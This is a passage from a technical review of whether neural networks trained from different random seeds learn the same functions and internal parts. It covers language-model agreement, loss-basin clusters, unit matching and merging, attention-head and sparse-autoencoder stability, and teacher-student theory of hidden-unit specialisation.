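Neural networks do not always learn examples in the same order, however. When Hacohen and colleagues gave every training image a random label, all the networks eventually memorised the labels, but in different orders. The shared order also disappeared on artificial images of striped patches and on points from two overlapping clouds. AdaBoost, a learning method that does not use neural networks, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. The agreement therefore seems to depend on both the networks and the structure of real data. When the data have no natural order, chance has more influence on what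 each copy learns first, but all the copies still end up doing the same job.

### Agreement between language models

Small language models agree less than these image classifiers do. *PolyPythias* compares ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy but often gave different answers to individual multiple-choice questions.

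The comparison uses Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, as Béna and Goodman do with their scores. A κ of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On two sets of science questions, κ rose to about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If chance agreement is 25%, two models with a κ of 0.5 give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

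*PolyPythias* suggests that agreement peaked early because the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers, and that it fell as they started to answer properly. The peak therefore probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. The final value shows that models can be equally accurate and still differ on many answers. But κ, like the disagreement rate, doesn't distinguish systematic differences from random ones. Some of the differences may come from guessing, since models this small have learned little and two guesses need not match.

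Only two of the fifty runs stood out in accuracy, both at the largest model size, and they look like failed runs rather than specialists. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, and statistics of their weights departed from the usual pattern long before their scores fell.

Copies that start from a large pretrained model can agree much more closely. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that also processes sound and video to predict the brain activity of people watching films. The study kept the model's own weights frozen and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, once for each of 15 seeds.

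As with reordered hidden units, differences between the adapters' weights do not imply different functions. Ying and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between two adapters' weight changes was 0.026, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But the changes that the adapters made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The weights differed largely because part of each adapter starts at random values and hardly changes during training.

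Ying and colleagues also isolated the part of each prediction that was unique to its seed. This part was about a tenth the size of the whole prediction. Its correlation with the recorded brain activity was −0.003, so it contributed nothing useful, as one would expect of a chance difference. Averaging more seeds stopped helping after about 12, but adding a model with a different architecture still improved the result. All 15 adapters shared one frozen model, so copies trained from scratch could differ more.

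### Unstable training and unfamiliar data

Copies differ more when training is unstable. Jordan took two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, and fine-tuned each (trained it further on a specific task) 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Some seeds do give better models here, but being worse at the whole task is not the same as specialising in a different part of it.

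Separately trained copies also differ more on unfamiliar test data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the standard test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan says the cause is unknown. Hacohen and colleagues saw a similar trend, with their networks agreeing less as the images became less like the training photographs.

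One possible reason is that several rules can fit the training data equally well. Ordinary test data resemble the training data, so they cannot show which rule a copy has learned, but unusual data can. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a clear case of this in language.

One study fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classifier. The study then tested the models on HANS, which contains pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does.

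| Test | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, same words, first sentence implies the second | 93% | 98% |
| HANS, same words, no implication | 5% | 55% |
| Swapped subject and object only | 0% | 66% |

On MNLI, two runs disagreed on 6.9% of examples on average. Their error was about 16%, so they were more alike than the calibration rule would predict. But on examples with the subject and object swapped, where guessing would score 50%, some runs were always wrong and others were right about two-thirds of the time.

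The runs apparently learned to rely on shared words to different degrees. They differ mostly in how well they generalise, and the table does not show a division of labour between them. Runs that relied less on this shortcut scored up to 50 points higher where it fails, while no run could have scored more than 5 points below another where it works.

### Clusters of solutions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found stronger signs of distinct solutions in the same 100 models. They moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and measured the loss along the way. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss, the barrier between them is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

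L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

For example, if both models have a loss of 0.4 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.5. A low barrier suggests that the models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each and higher barriers between them. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to grammatical structure. Juneja and colleagues found the clusters using only ordinary MNLI examples, but a model's cluster helped to predict its HANS score. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the splits by basin and by HANS score as essentially equivalent. This is slightly too strong, since Juneja and colleagues found intermediate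 behaviour in models near the boundary.

The clusters also had partly opposite weaknesses. Models that relied on shared words tended to be less prone than grammar-sensitive models to another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept. A pair with one model from each cluster would therefore have somewhat complementary strengths, although even the best of the 100 runs got only 24% of sentences like this one right.

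More training would not necessarily bring the clusters together. In a second task, identifying duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues found that some models near the boundary moved into the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly there. Early chance differences can therefore have a lasting effect on the rule a model follows. Each run still reaches its cluster independently of the others, so mixed pairs are no more common than 2p(1 − p).

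A model's internal activity can indicate which rule it has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines small models trained on sequences of brackets. Their attention heads, the components that gather information from other positions in a sequence, sometimes followed the nested structure of the brackets. Models in which at least one head did this on familiar sequences were more likely to apply a nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, and the same head can behave very differently on new data.

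### Near the threshold of an ability

Runs with different seeds can also split into successes and failures when a model is barely large enough for a task, or has barely enough data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them on length 40, using hundreds of seeds. At the smallest sizes, every model failed the longer problems. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs succeeded while others still failed, with few in between. As model size increased further, the share of successful runs grew until most succeeded.

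Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion weights. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Share of MMLU in the training data | Result across 80 seeds |
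|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

Guessing among the four options gives 25%. The runs near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU data, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format on every seed. The two clusters in the smaller model also appeared in the loss, which varies continuously, so they were not an artefact of marking answers simply right or wrong.

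Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) connect these findings in *Position*. They argue that random variation near a threshold produces clusters of behaviour, each corresponding to a different basin and a different internal mechanism. The account is plausible, but its evidence comes from separate studies of addition, sentence pairs and brackets. The clusters also differ in kind, because the BERT models followed different rules, whereas the failed Qwen models had not learned to answer the questions.

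Zhao and colleagues suggest that the clusters arise because abilities compete for limited capacity in a small model, and the seed influences which ability gets more of it. If so, the runs that fail at MMLU should be better at something else, such as predicting news text, and models trained from different seeds could have different strengths. Two clusters of MMLU scores do not establish such a trade-off. Testing for it would require measuring both abilities in every run and checking whether runs that are worse at one are better at the other.

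## Do separately trained copies build the same internal parts?

Copies that give similar answers could still have different internal parts. To check, researchers must first match units between the networks, because permutation symmetry makes a unit's position arbitrary.

### Matching units

The usual method is to run the same inputs through both networks and correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other. Suppose each network has a layer of three units, with these correlations:

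| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Comparing the units by position gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.33, which makes the networks look quite different. The units can be paired one to one in six ways. The best pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, which gives 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.1, an average of 0.7. The next best pairs A2 with B2 and totals 1.9. A layer with hundreds of units has far too many pairings to try one by one, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly.

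A looser method pairs each unit with its best match, even if another unit has the same one. A1 and A2 then both pair with B2, the average rises to 0.87, and B3 is left unmatched. A2 has a good counterpart, but it is the same as A1's, which suggests that network A uses two units for something that network B covers with one.

### Shared units and shared subspaces

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, were the first to test systematically whether separately trained copies build the same internal parts. They trained four copies of a modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The original AlexNet is partly divided into two halves, one of which tends to specialise in colour, so they removed that division to study only the structure that training produces.

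When each unit was matched with the unit it correlated with most in the other network, the correlations in the first layer ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Some features therefore appeared almost unchanged in both networks, while others had no single-unit counterpart. The same was true of the next four layers. Of the five, the first layer matched best on average and the fourth worst. The results were similar with mutual information, a measure that also detects non-linear relationships.

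Most units had the same partner under the one-to-one method as under the looser method. When the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, as with A2 in the example. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks sometimes have different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six has to be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

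They also found that networks share subspaces more than they share individual units. The subspace of a group of units is the set of all weighted sums of their activities. Suppose one network has two units with activities u and v, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and another has units with activities u + v and u − v. No unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. But u is half the sum of the second network's activities, and v is half their difference, so the next layer can get the same information from either pair.

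Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, applied a stricter test. Two groups of units match only if weighted sums of each group can reproduce every unit in the other to within an error ε, set as a fraction of the size of that unit's activity. If ε is 0.5, the sums must account for at least 75% of the unit's squared activity. The algorithm starts with all the units in both layers, removes any that the other network cannot reproduce, and repeats the check because each removal leaves fewer units to build from. The score is the share of units that remain.

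Wang and colleagues trained five copies of each of several image classifiers, and almost all the convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) had very low similarity scores. The test can give a low score even when two networks overlap substantially, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that networks share subspaces.

For example, suppose one network has units u and v, and the other has u + v and an unrelated signal w that varies as much as u. With ε at 0.5, the algorithm removes u and v, because the second network can reproduce each of them only with an error of 0.71. The first network then has no units left to reproduce u + v, so the algorithm removes that unit too, and the score is 0. The CKA of the same two layers is 0.63. The low scores therefore rule out a complete correspondence between most units, but not a large partial one.

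### When the similarity appears

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared separately trained copies using three kinds of mapping. The strictest only reorders units, the second rotates or reflects the whole representation, and the third allows any linear transformation. Rotation aligned the copies almost as well as the most flexible mapping. Reordering gave lower scores, though still well above chance.

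They then tested whether individual units matter or only the subspace. They applied a random rotation to one network's activity, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units but leaves the subspace unchanged, and matched the units again. These are the lowest and highest scores across the layers of networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
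| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

If the copies shared only a subspace, random mixtures of units would match as well as the original units. The mixtures matched less well in nearly every layer, so these networks also share some individual units. Vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers, showed no such difference, so whether individual units recur depends partly on the architecture.

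Most of the similarity appeared early in training. Kapoor and colleagues compared image classifiers after each of their first ten passes through the data, and nearly all the eventual similarity was present after the first pass, well before accuracy levelled off. In copies of the language model Pythia-160M, similarity generally peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), about 3% of the way through training. It then stayed level or fell slightly, although the models kept getting better at predicting text.

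Kapoor and colleagues conclude that copies are similar more because of the data and the architecture than because of the final solution to the task. A network trained without labels showed the same timing, which supports this view. But a network can learn a good deal about the task in one pass through ImageNet, which has more than a million images, and they did not measure what happened during that pass. They also acknowledge that their scores could miss small changes that matter for the task.

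In the image classifiers, similarity was highest in the early layers and fell with depth. When Kapoor and colleagues tested the classifiers on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches and silhouettes, the early layers stayed about as similar as before, but the later layers diverged further. This fits the earlier finding that copies disagree more on unfamiliar data. In the language models, similarity did not fall with depth.

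### Averaging two networks

Correlated units respond to the same inputs, but the two networks may use them differently. Averaging the networks' weights after matching their units tests this more directly, because the averaged network works only if the matched units also have compatible outgoing connections.

Averaging two networks can fail even when they compute the same function. The earlier network, with incoming weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −1) and outgoing weights 1 and 3, outputs 5.5 on the input (2, 1). Suppose a second network has the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging position by position gives two identical units, each with incoming weights (1, −0.25) and an outgoing weight of 2, so the output on the same input is 2 × 1.75 + 2 × 1.75 = 7. Reordering the second network's units to match the first before averaging gives back the original network. *Model Merging* (2026) calls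 this symmetry a primary obstacle to averaging separately trained networks.

In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that separately trained networks lie in a single loss basin once their units are in a suitable order. If so, the loss should stay low along the straight line between the two networks' weights. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2023 study that supported the conjecture. One of the 2023 study's methods looks for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together.

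Even after matching, the averaged network can perform poorly because its activity is too weak, as *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. If two matched units have the same variance and correlation r, their average has (1 + r)/2 times that variance. A correlation of 0.3 leaves only 65% of the variance, and this reduction can compound from layer to layer. Jordan and colleagues found that rescaling the activity afterwards can correct this.

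Unless their units are matched, the midpoint between two separately trained networks often has a much higher loss than either network, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). A curved path of low loss may still connect them, but a straight one typically requires matched units or a shared early period of training. A shared start is not always enough. The 100 BERT models in the previous section all began with the same pretrained weights, yet Juneja and colleagues found barriers of high loss between the two clusters.

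Another approach gives each unit a built-in identity, which makes matching unnecessary. In an ordinary layer, the starting weights determine which unit learns which feature. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) analyse layers in which part of each unit's weights is fixed and is the same in every training run.

For example, suppose two units have fixed weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), to which training adds adjustable weights. The task needs one unit with total weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). The adjustable weights can all be zero if each unit takes the role that matches its fixed weights, but they must be (−1, 1) and (1, −1) if the units swap roles. Training tends to favour small weights, so each unit should take the same role with most seeds.

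Built-in differences between units help only if they change what the units do with the data. If the two inputs in this example are always equal, the fixed weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect, so neither unit is better suited to either role. Bürgin and colleagues use this kind of redundancy to explain why only some asymmetric designs allow averaging without matching.

CKA is a poor guide to whether two models will merge well. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, studied 392 merges of image models fine-tuned for different tasks. For each image, they checked how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. This overlap correlated with the quality of the merged model at 0.67, or 0.70 when they also took the models' training methods into account. CKA correlated with it at 0.25. The study did not test copies trained from different seeds,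 so the result may not apply to them.

### Attention heads and circuits

Attention heads in language models often have more recognisable roles than single units. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia-14M interprets ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the standard version of the model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling these heads made the model's representations of the nouns match human judgements of meaning less well.

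They then looked for the same behaviour in nine more training runs with different seeds. The strongest head of this kind developed at about the same time in every run, with the largest changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. But it was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the standard version, so the corresponding heads in the other runs may matter less. The heads' role may also be simpler than it looks. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two original heads mostly attended to "of", which suggests that it largely attends to the previous word.

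Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether heads recur, without first picking a role to look for. They trained 26 small language model designs, most 50 times. For every head, they recorded which words attended to which on 100 prompts, then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the last layer. A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of heads recur, because attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads can score well above zero, and because two heads can be matched to the same partner.

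When Bali and colleagues allowed matches between layers, most heads still matched a head at the same depth, but middle-layer heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer. This is consistent with a role that can form in either layer 3 or layer 4. In the deeper layers, unstable heads were more important to the model than the stable heads beside them.

Part of the variation comes from the training method. When Bali and colleagues used a version of the optimiser that keeps weights small, heads became much more similar across seeds. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. Copies can therefore reach similar totals even when individual heads contribute differently.

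Models sometimes solve the same task with different mechanisms. One example is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this, while Pythia models of several sizes use another. Sun and Toneva (2026) confirmed the difference in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, using a score that does not require describing the mechanism.

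One test of whether two models share a mechanism starts by making variants of each model, altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. It then checks whether the other model's activity is about as similar to the original's as the variants' activity is. A score of 1 means the test cannot distinguish the models' mechanisms, and 0 means it always can. The average score was 0.73 for pairs within one model family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 for pairs from different families.

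GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture and training data, so this result does not show that seeds produce different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva also built transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others looked for duplicates, but variants of every design were more than 96% accurate. High accuracy is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism, although training might not find all of these solutions. The BERT clusters are better evidence of different mechanisms in copies that differ only by seed.

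### Seeds in the analysis tool

Some differences between copies may come from the tool used to examine them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to describe another network's activity as a combination of features. It approximates the activity h as

h ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction, or feature, and zⱼ is its strength. Only a few strengths are above zero for any one input. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a recognisable subject, such as food or jazz. But the autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two of them can find different features in the same network.

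In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured this effect by training pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same text model. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each feature only one match.

| Features per autoencoder | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
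| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As the autoencoders grew wider, the share of features that matched fell, but the number rose. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. As evidence, they found that about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature autoencoder also appeared in every larger one, and that common features were more likely to reappear. However, the autoencoders differed in more than width, because the widest could use 64 features at a time and the others only 32.

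Unstable features also seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions.

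But together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace of activity in every run. The autoencoders used different sets of directions to cover it, just as u + v and u − v span the same space as u and v.

Match rates also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the rates rise with more training, but reach only 19.8% for one type of autoencoder when a match requires a cosine similarity of 0.9. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares methods on Pythia-160M. Two of them reconstructed the activity about equally well but had consistency scores of 0.46 and 0.82. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method makes features more stable across seeds.

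A comparison between two copies therefore needs a baseline from within one copy. If two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on different language models, matched on 54.5% of their features, that would not show that the models differ, because two autoencoders trained on the same model might match no better.

Separately trained copies mostly share their overall function and much of the subspace in which they represent their inputs. They vary more in which unit, head or layer does a particular job. For example, two Pythia-14M runs may both have a head for ambiguous nouns, but in layer 3 of one and layer 4 of the other. Comparing only layer 3 could then suggest that the first model had specialised, even though the two models have not divided the work.

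## Why do hidden units inside one network take different roles?

Unlike separately trained copies of a network, hidden units within one network share an error, so what one unit learns changes what is left for the others to learn. For networks small enough to analyse exactly, researchers have worked out how this coupling can lead to a division of labour.

### Student and teacher networks

To tell whether hidden units have divided a task, researchers need to know the task's parts. In the teacher–student setup, the parts are the hidden units of one network, the teacher, which has fixed random weights. Researchers feed the teacher random inputs, record its outputs as labels, and train a second network, the student, on those inputs and labels. The labels include only the teacher's total output, not what each of its hidden units contributes.

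Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed a version in which every outgoing weight is 1 and only the student's incoming weights change. The units are sigmoidal, meaning that φ is S-shaped, and here it levels off at −1 for very negative totals and at 1 for very positive ones.

Two tables of numbers describe the student's progress. If wᵢ holds the incoming weights of student unit i, and vₙ those of teacher unit n, their entries are

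Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ

Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ

R shows how closely each student unit matches each teacher unit. The second table, the student overlap matrix, shows how similar the student units are to one another. It is usually written Q, but it is unrelated to the Q that measures structural modularity.

When there are many inputs, these overlaps and the teacher's own are enough to calculate the student's average error on new examples and how it will change. With three units in each network, Saad and Solla could follow 15 numbers instead of thousands of weights. Goldt, Advani and colleagues later proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) that this description becomes exact as the number of inputs grows, provided φ is smooth and bounded.

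### The plateau and the escape

Saad and Solla gave a student with three hidden units a teacher with three unrelated units of equal importance. The student's error fell quickly, stayed almost level for a long time, then fell to zero. For a small learning rate, their equations give these values:

| | On the plateau | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Student unit's overlap with one teacher unit | 0.26 | 1 |
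| Its overlap with each of the other two | 0.26 | 0 |
| Overlap between two student units | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average error | 0.0203 | 0 |

On the plateau, every student unit is the same blend of all three teacher units. The student's error is about 96% lower than the 0.5 it would get by always outputting zero. This is the lowest error it can reach while its units are all alike, so the units must become different for the error to fall further.

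The push to separate is very weak at first. If each student unit moves slightly towards a different teacher unit, and half that distance away from each of the other two, the error stays the same to a first approximation. But the push grows with the difference between the units, so the difference grows exponentially.

Even a minute difference eventually matters because it grows exponentially. Saad and Solla started with student-teacher overlaps of at most 10⁻¹². A difference takes about 25 time constants to grow from 10⁻¹² to 0.1, where one time constant is the time it takes to grow 2.7-fold. Starting from 10⁻³, it would take fewer than five. In large networks, the time constant is roughly proportional to the number of hidden units. A lower learning rate also lengthens the plateau.

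A perfectly symmetrical student would never leave the plateau, because units with equal weights receive equal gradients and so stay equal. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds the same behaviour in a related model, where a student that starts exactly symmetrical stays on the plateau, but a small random asymmetry grows exponentially until the student leaves.

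The student's starting weights determine which of its units ends up matching which teacher unit. The three jobs themselves come from the teacher, not from these weights. If the teacher's units are equally important, the student's units all specialise at about the same time. If some matter more, the student's units specialise one after another, starting with the one that matches the most important teacher unit.

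The student and teacher need not have the same number of units. When the student has fewer, each student unit learns to imitate one teacher unit but keeps some overlap with the unmatched ones, so the student units share the task of imitating those. When the student has more, several of its units can imitate the same teacher unit. In an example from *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), four student units learn from two teacher units, and two student units end up imitating each.

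Symmetry breaking is necessary for specialisation but not sufficient, because units can become different without specialising. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) finds two kinds of solution in which the student's units are no longer interchangeable. In one, they align with particular teacher units. In the other, called the memorisation branch, they align with none, and the student does poorly on new examples.

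A student can also learn something useful without specialising. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) describes a phase in which the student matches a quadratic approximation of the teacher without aligning with the teacher's weights. Part of the student aligns with the teacher only when there is more data, and this alignment lowers the error further.

### Does the type of unit matter?

Goldt and colleagues compared sigmoidal units with rectified linear units (ReLU), which return the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained students with five hidden units on teachers with two, again training only the incoming weights. In the sigmoidal student, two units each matched a different teacher unit, and the other three contributed almost nothing. In the ReLU student, all five units overlapped with the teacher. Goldt and colleagues concluded that sigmoidal networks specialise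 one-to-one, whereas ReLU networks do not because a sum of two ReLU units is easy to rewrite as a sum of five.

This kind of specialisation did not make the sigmoidal student accurate. Goldt and colleagues had added a little noise to the labels, and the three spare units picked it up. For a small learning rate, the final error is proportional to

L + M/√3

where M is the number of teacher units and L is the number of spare student units. With M = 2, three spare units make the error 3.6 times as large as it would be with none.

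The roles changed when the outgoing weights could learn too. Two of the student's five sigmoidal units then matched the first teacher unit and three matched the second. The outgoing weights within each group added up to roughly the teacher's outgoing weight. Each group therefore averaged several estimates of one teacher unit, which reduced the effect of the noise. Larger students now had lower error, although some got stuck with their units unevenly divided between the two teacher units.

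ReLU units can specialise when the student and teacher are the same size. In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) calculated which solutions are typical for a given amount of training data. In ReLU networks, specialisation appeared gradually once there were enough data. In sigmoidal networks with more than three hidden units, it appeared abruptly. An unspecialised solution also persisted alongside the specialised one in these sigmoidal networks, even with very large training sets, and this can delay learning.

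ReLU networks also had a second kind of specialised solution, in which each student unit overlapped less with one teacher unit than with the others. In large networks, both kinds performed almost equally well. Oostwal and colleagues studied a simplified, very noisy form of training, so their results do not show how quickly gradient descent would reach either solution.

In the comparison by Goldt and colleagues, another complication is that the sigmoidal and ReLU networks differed in their starting weights as well as in φ. The sigmoidal networks started with weights of variance 1, while the ReLU networks started with a variance of 1/√N, where N is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, that is about 0.036.

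Jarvis and colleagues showed that the starting weights could reverse the result. With carefully chosen weights, they trained a ReLU student that specialised and a sigmoidal student that did not. They then varied the starting weights systematically in a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one. They set the student's outgoing weights to

(r cos θ, r sin θ)

where r controls their overall size and θ how unequal they are. If r is 1, an angle of zero gives weights of 1 and 0, and an angle of 45° gives 0.71 and 0.71.

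In both sigmoidal and ReLU networks, inequality between the outgoing weights had the strongest effect on whether one unit ended up doing the whole job. The overall size of the weights also mattered. These results refute the simple rule that sigmoidal networks specialise and ReLU networks do not. The type of unit can still matter, since Oostwal and colleagues found clear differences between the two.

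### A race between two pathways

To explain the effect of the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues used a network with two hidden units, one output and no φ, so each unit outputs its total. Each unit forms a pathway from the input to the output, and the two pathways race to fit the data. The data contain one feature, a direction in the input that predicts the output with strength s.

Suppose a pathway has outgoing weight h and incoming weight u along the feature. Its strength is ω = hu. If the inputs are whitened (rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance), the network has learned the task when the two strengths add up to s. The part still to be learned is E = s − ω₁ − ω₂. With very small steps, gradient descent changes h at the rate uE and u at the rate hE, measuring time in units of one over the learning rate. The pathway's speed then follows in three steps:

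1. h² and u² both change at the rate 2huE. Their difference, λ = h² − u², therefore stays constant throughout training. Jarvis and colleagues call λ the weight imbalance.
2. The strength ω changes at the rate (h² + u²)E.
3. Since (h² + u²)² = (h² − u²)² + 4h²u², the rate in step 2 equals √(λ² + 4ω²) × E.

For a pathway training alone, ω approaches s, and the square root approaches

k = √(4s² + λ²)

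In the full solution, k sets the exponential rate of learning. If s is 1, a balanced pathway with λ = 0 has k = 2, and a pathway with λ = 3 has k = √13 ≈ 3.6.

The difference is much larger at the start. When ω is 0.001, the square root is 0.002 for the balanced pathway and 3 for the unbalanced one, so the unbalanced pathway initially grows 1,500 times as fast. Jarvis and colleagues define a pathway's escaping time as the moment its strength reaches some small threshold, and its hitting time as the moment it comes within that threshold of its final value. With a starting strength of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.01, each pathway would take this long on its own:

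| Imbalance λ | k | Escaping time | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.16 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.003 | 1.35 |

On its own, the balanced pathway would start learning just before the unbalanced one finished. When they train together, the unbalanced pathway removes most of the shared error E, which slows the balanced pathway because its growth rate is proportional to E. By the end, the unbalanced pathway has a strength of 0.998, and the balanced one has only grown from 0.001 to 0.002.

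Because E is the same for both pathways, the equations also give the final split for other starting weights:

| Imbalances | Starting strengths | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.998 and 0.002 |

A pathway does not take over just because it starts stronger. Two balanced pathways keep the ratio they started with, so one that starts twice as strong ends up doing two-thirds of the job. One pathway takes over only if it is much more unbalanced than the other. Jarvis and colleagues found the same pattern over a wide range of imbalances, with specialisation favoured by increasing the faster pathway's imbalance and hindered by increasing the slower one's.

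The race involves only one feature, so it cannot explain how the losing unit would take a different role. Linear units would not explain this either, because a linear network's output depends only on the combined effect of its units. Goldt and colleagues note that linear networks have no transition from a plateau to specialised units.

The derivation also assumes that each pathway points along the feature from early in training. Earlier work found that linear networks align quickly, but a unit in a non-linear network may turn towards its feature slowly. The formula for k gives the same speed for λ = 3 and λ = −3, although outgoing weights are larger when λ = 3 and incoming weights are larger when λ = −3. Jarvis and colleagues consider only pathways with larger outgoing weights, because other work links larger incoming weights to training that barely changes what the hidden units respond to.

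In *Get rich quick* (2024), Kunin, Raventós and colleagues found that units in linear networks learn new features rapidly only from balanced starts, but that an imbalance towards larger outgoing weights can speed up feature learning in ReLU networks. The linear race may therefore not reliably predict what non-linear units learn, even if it correctly predicts which pathway will win.

### Imbalance in non-linear networks

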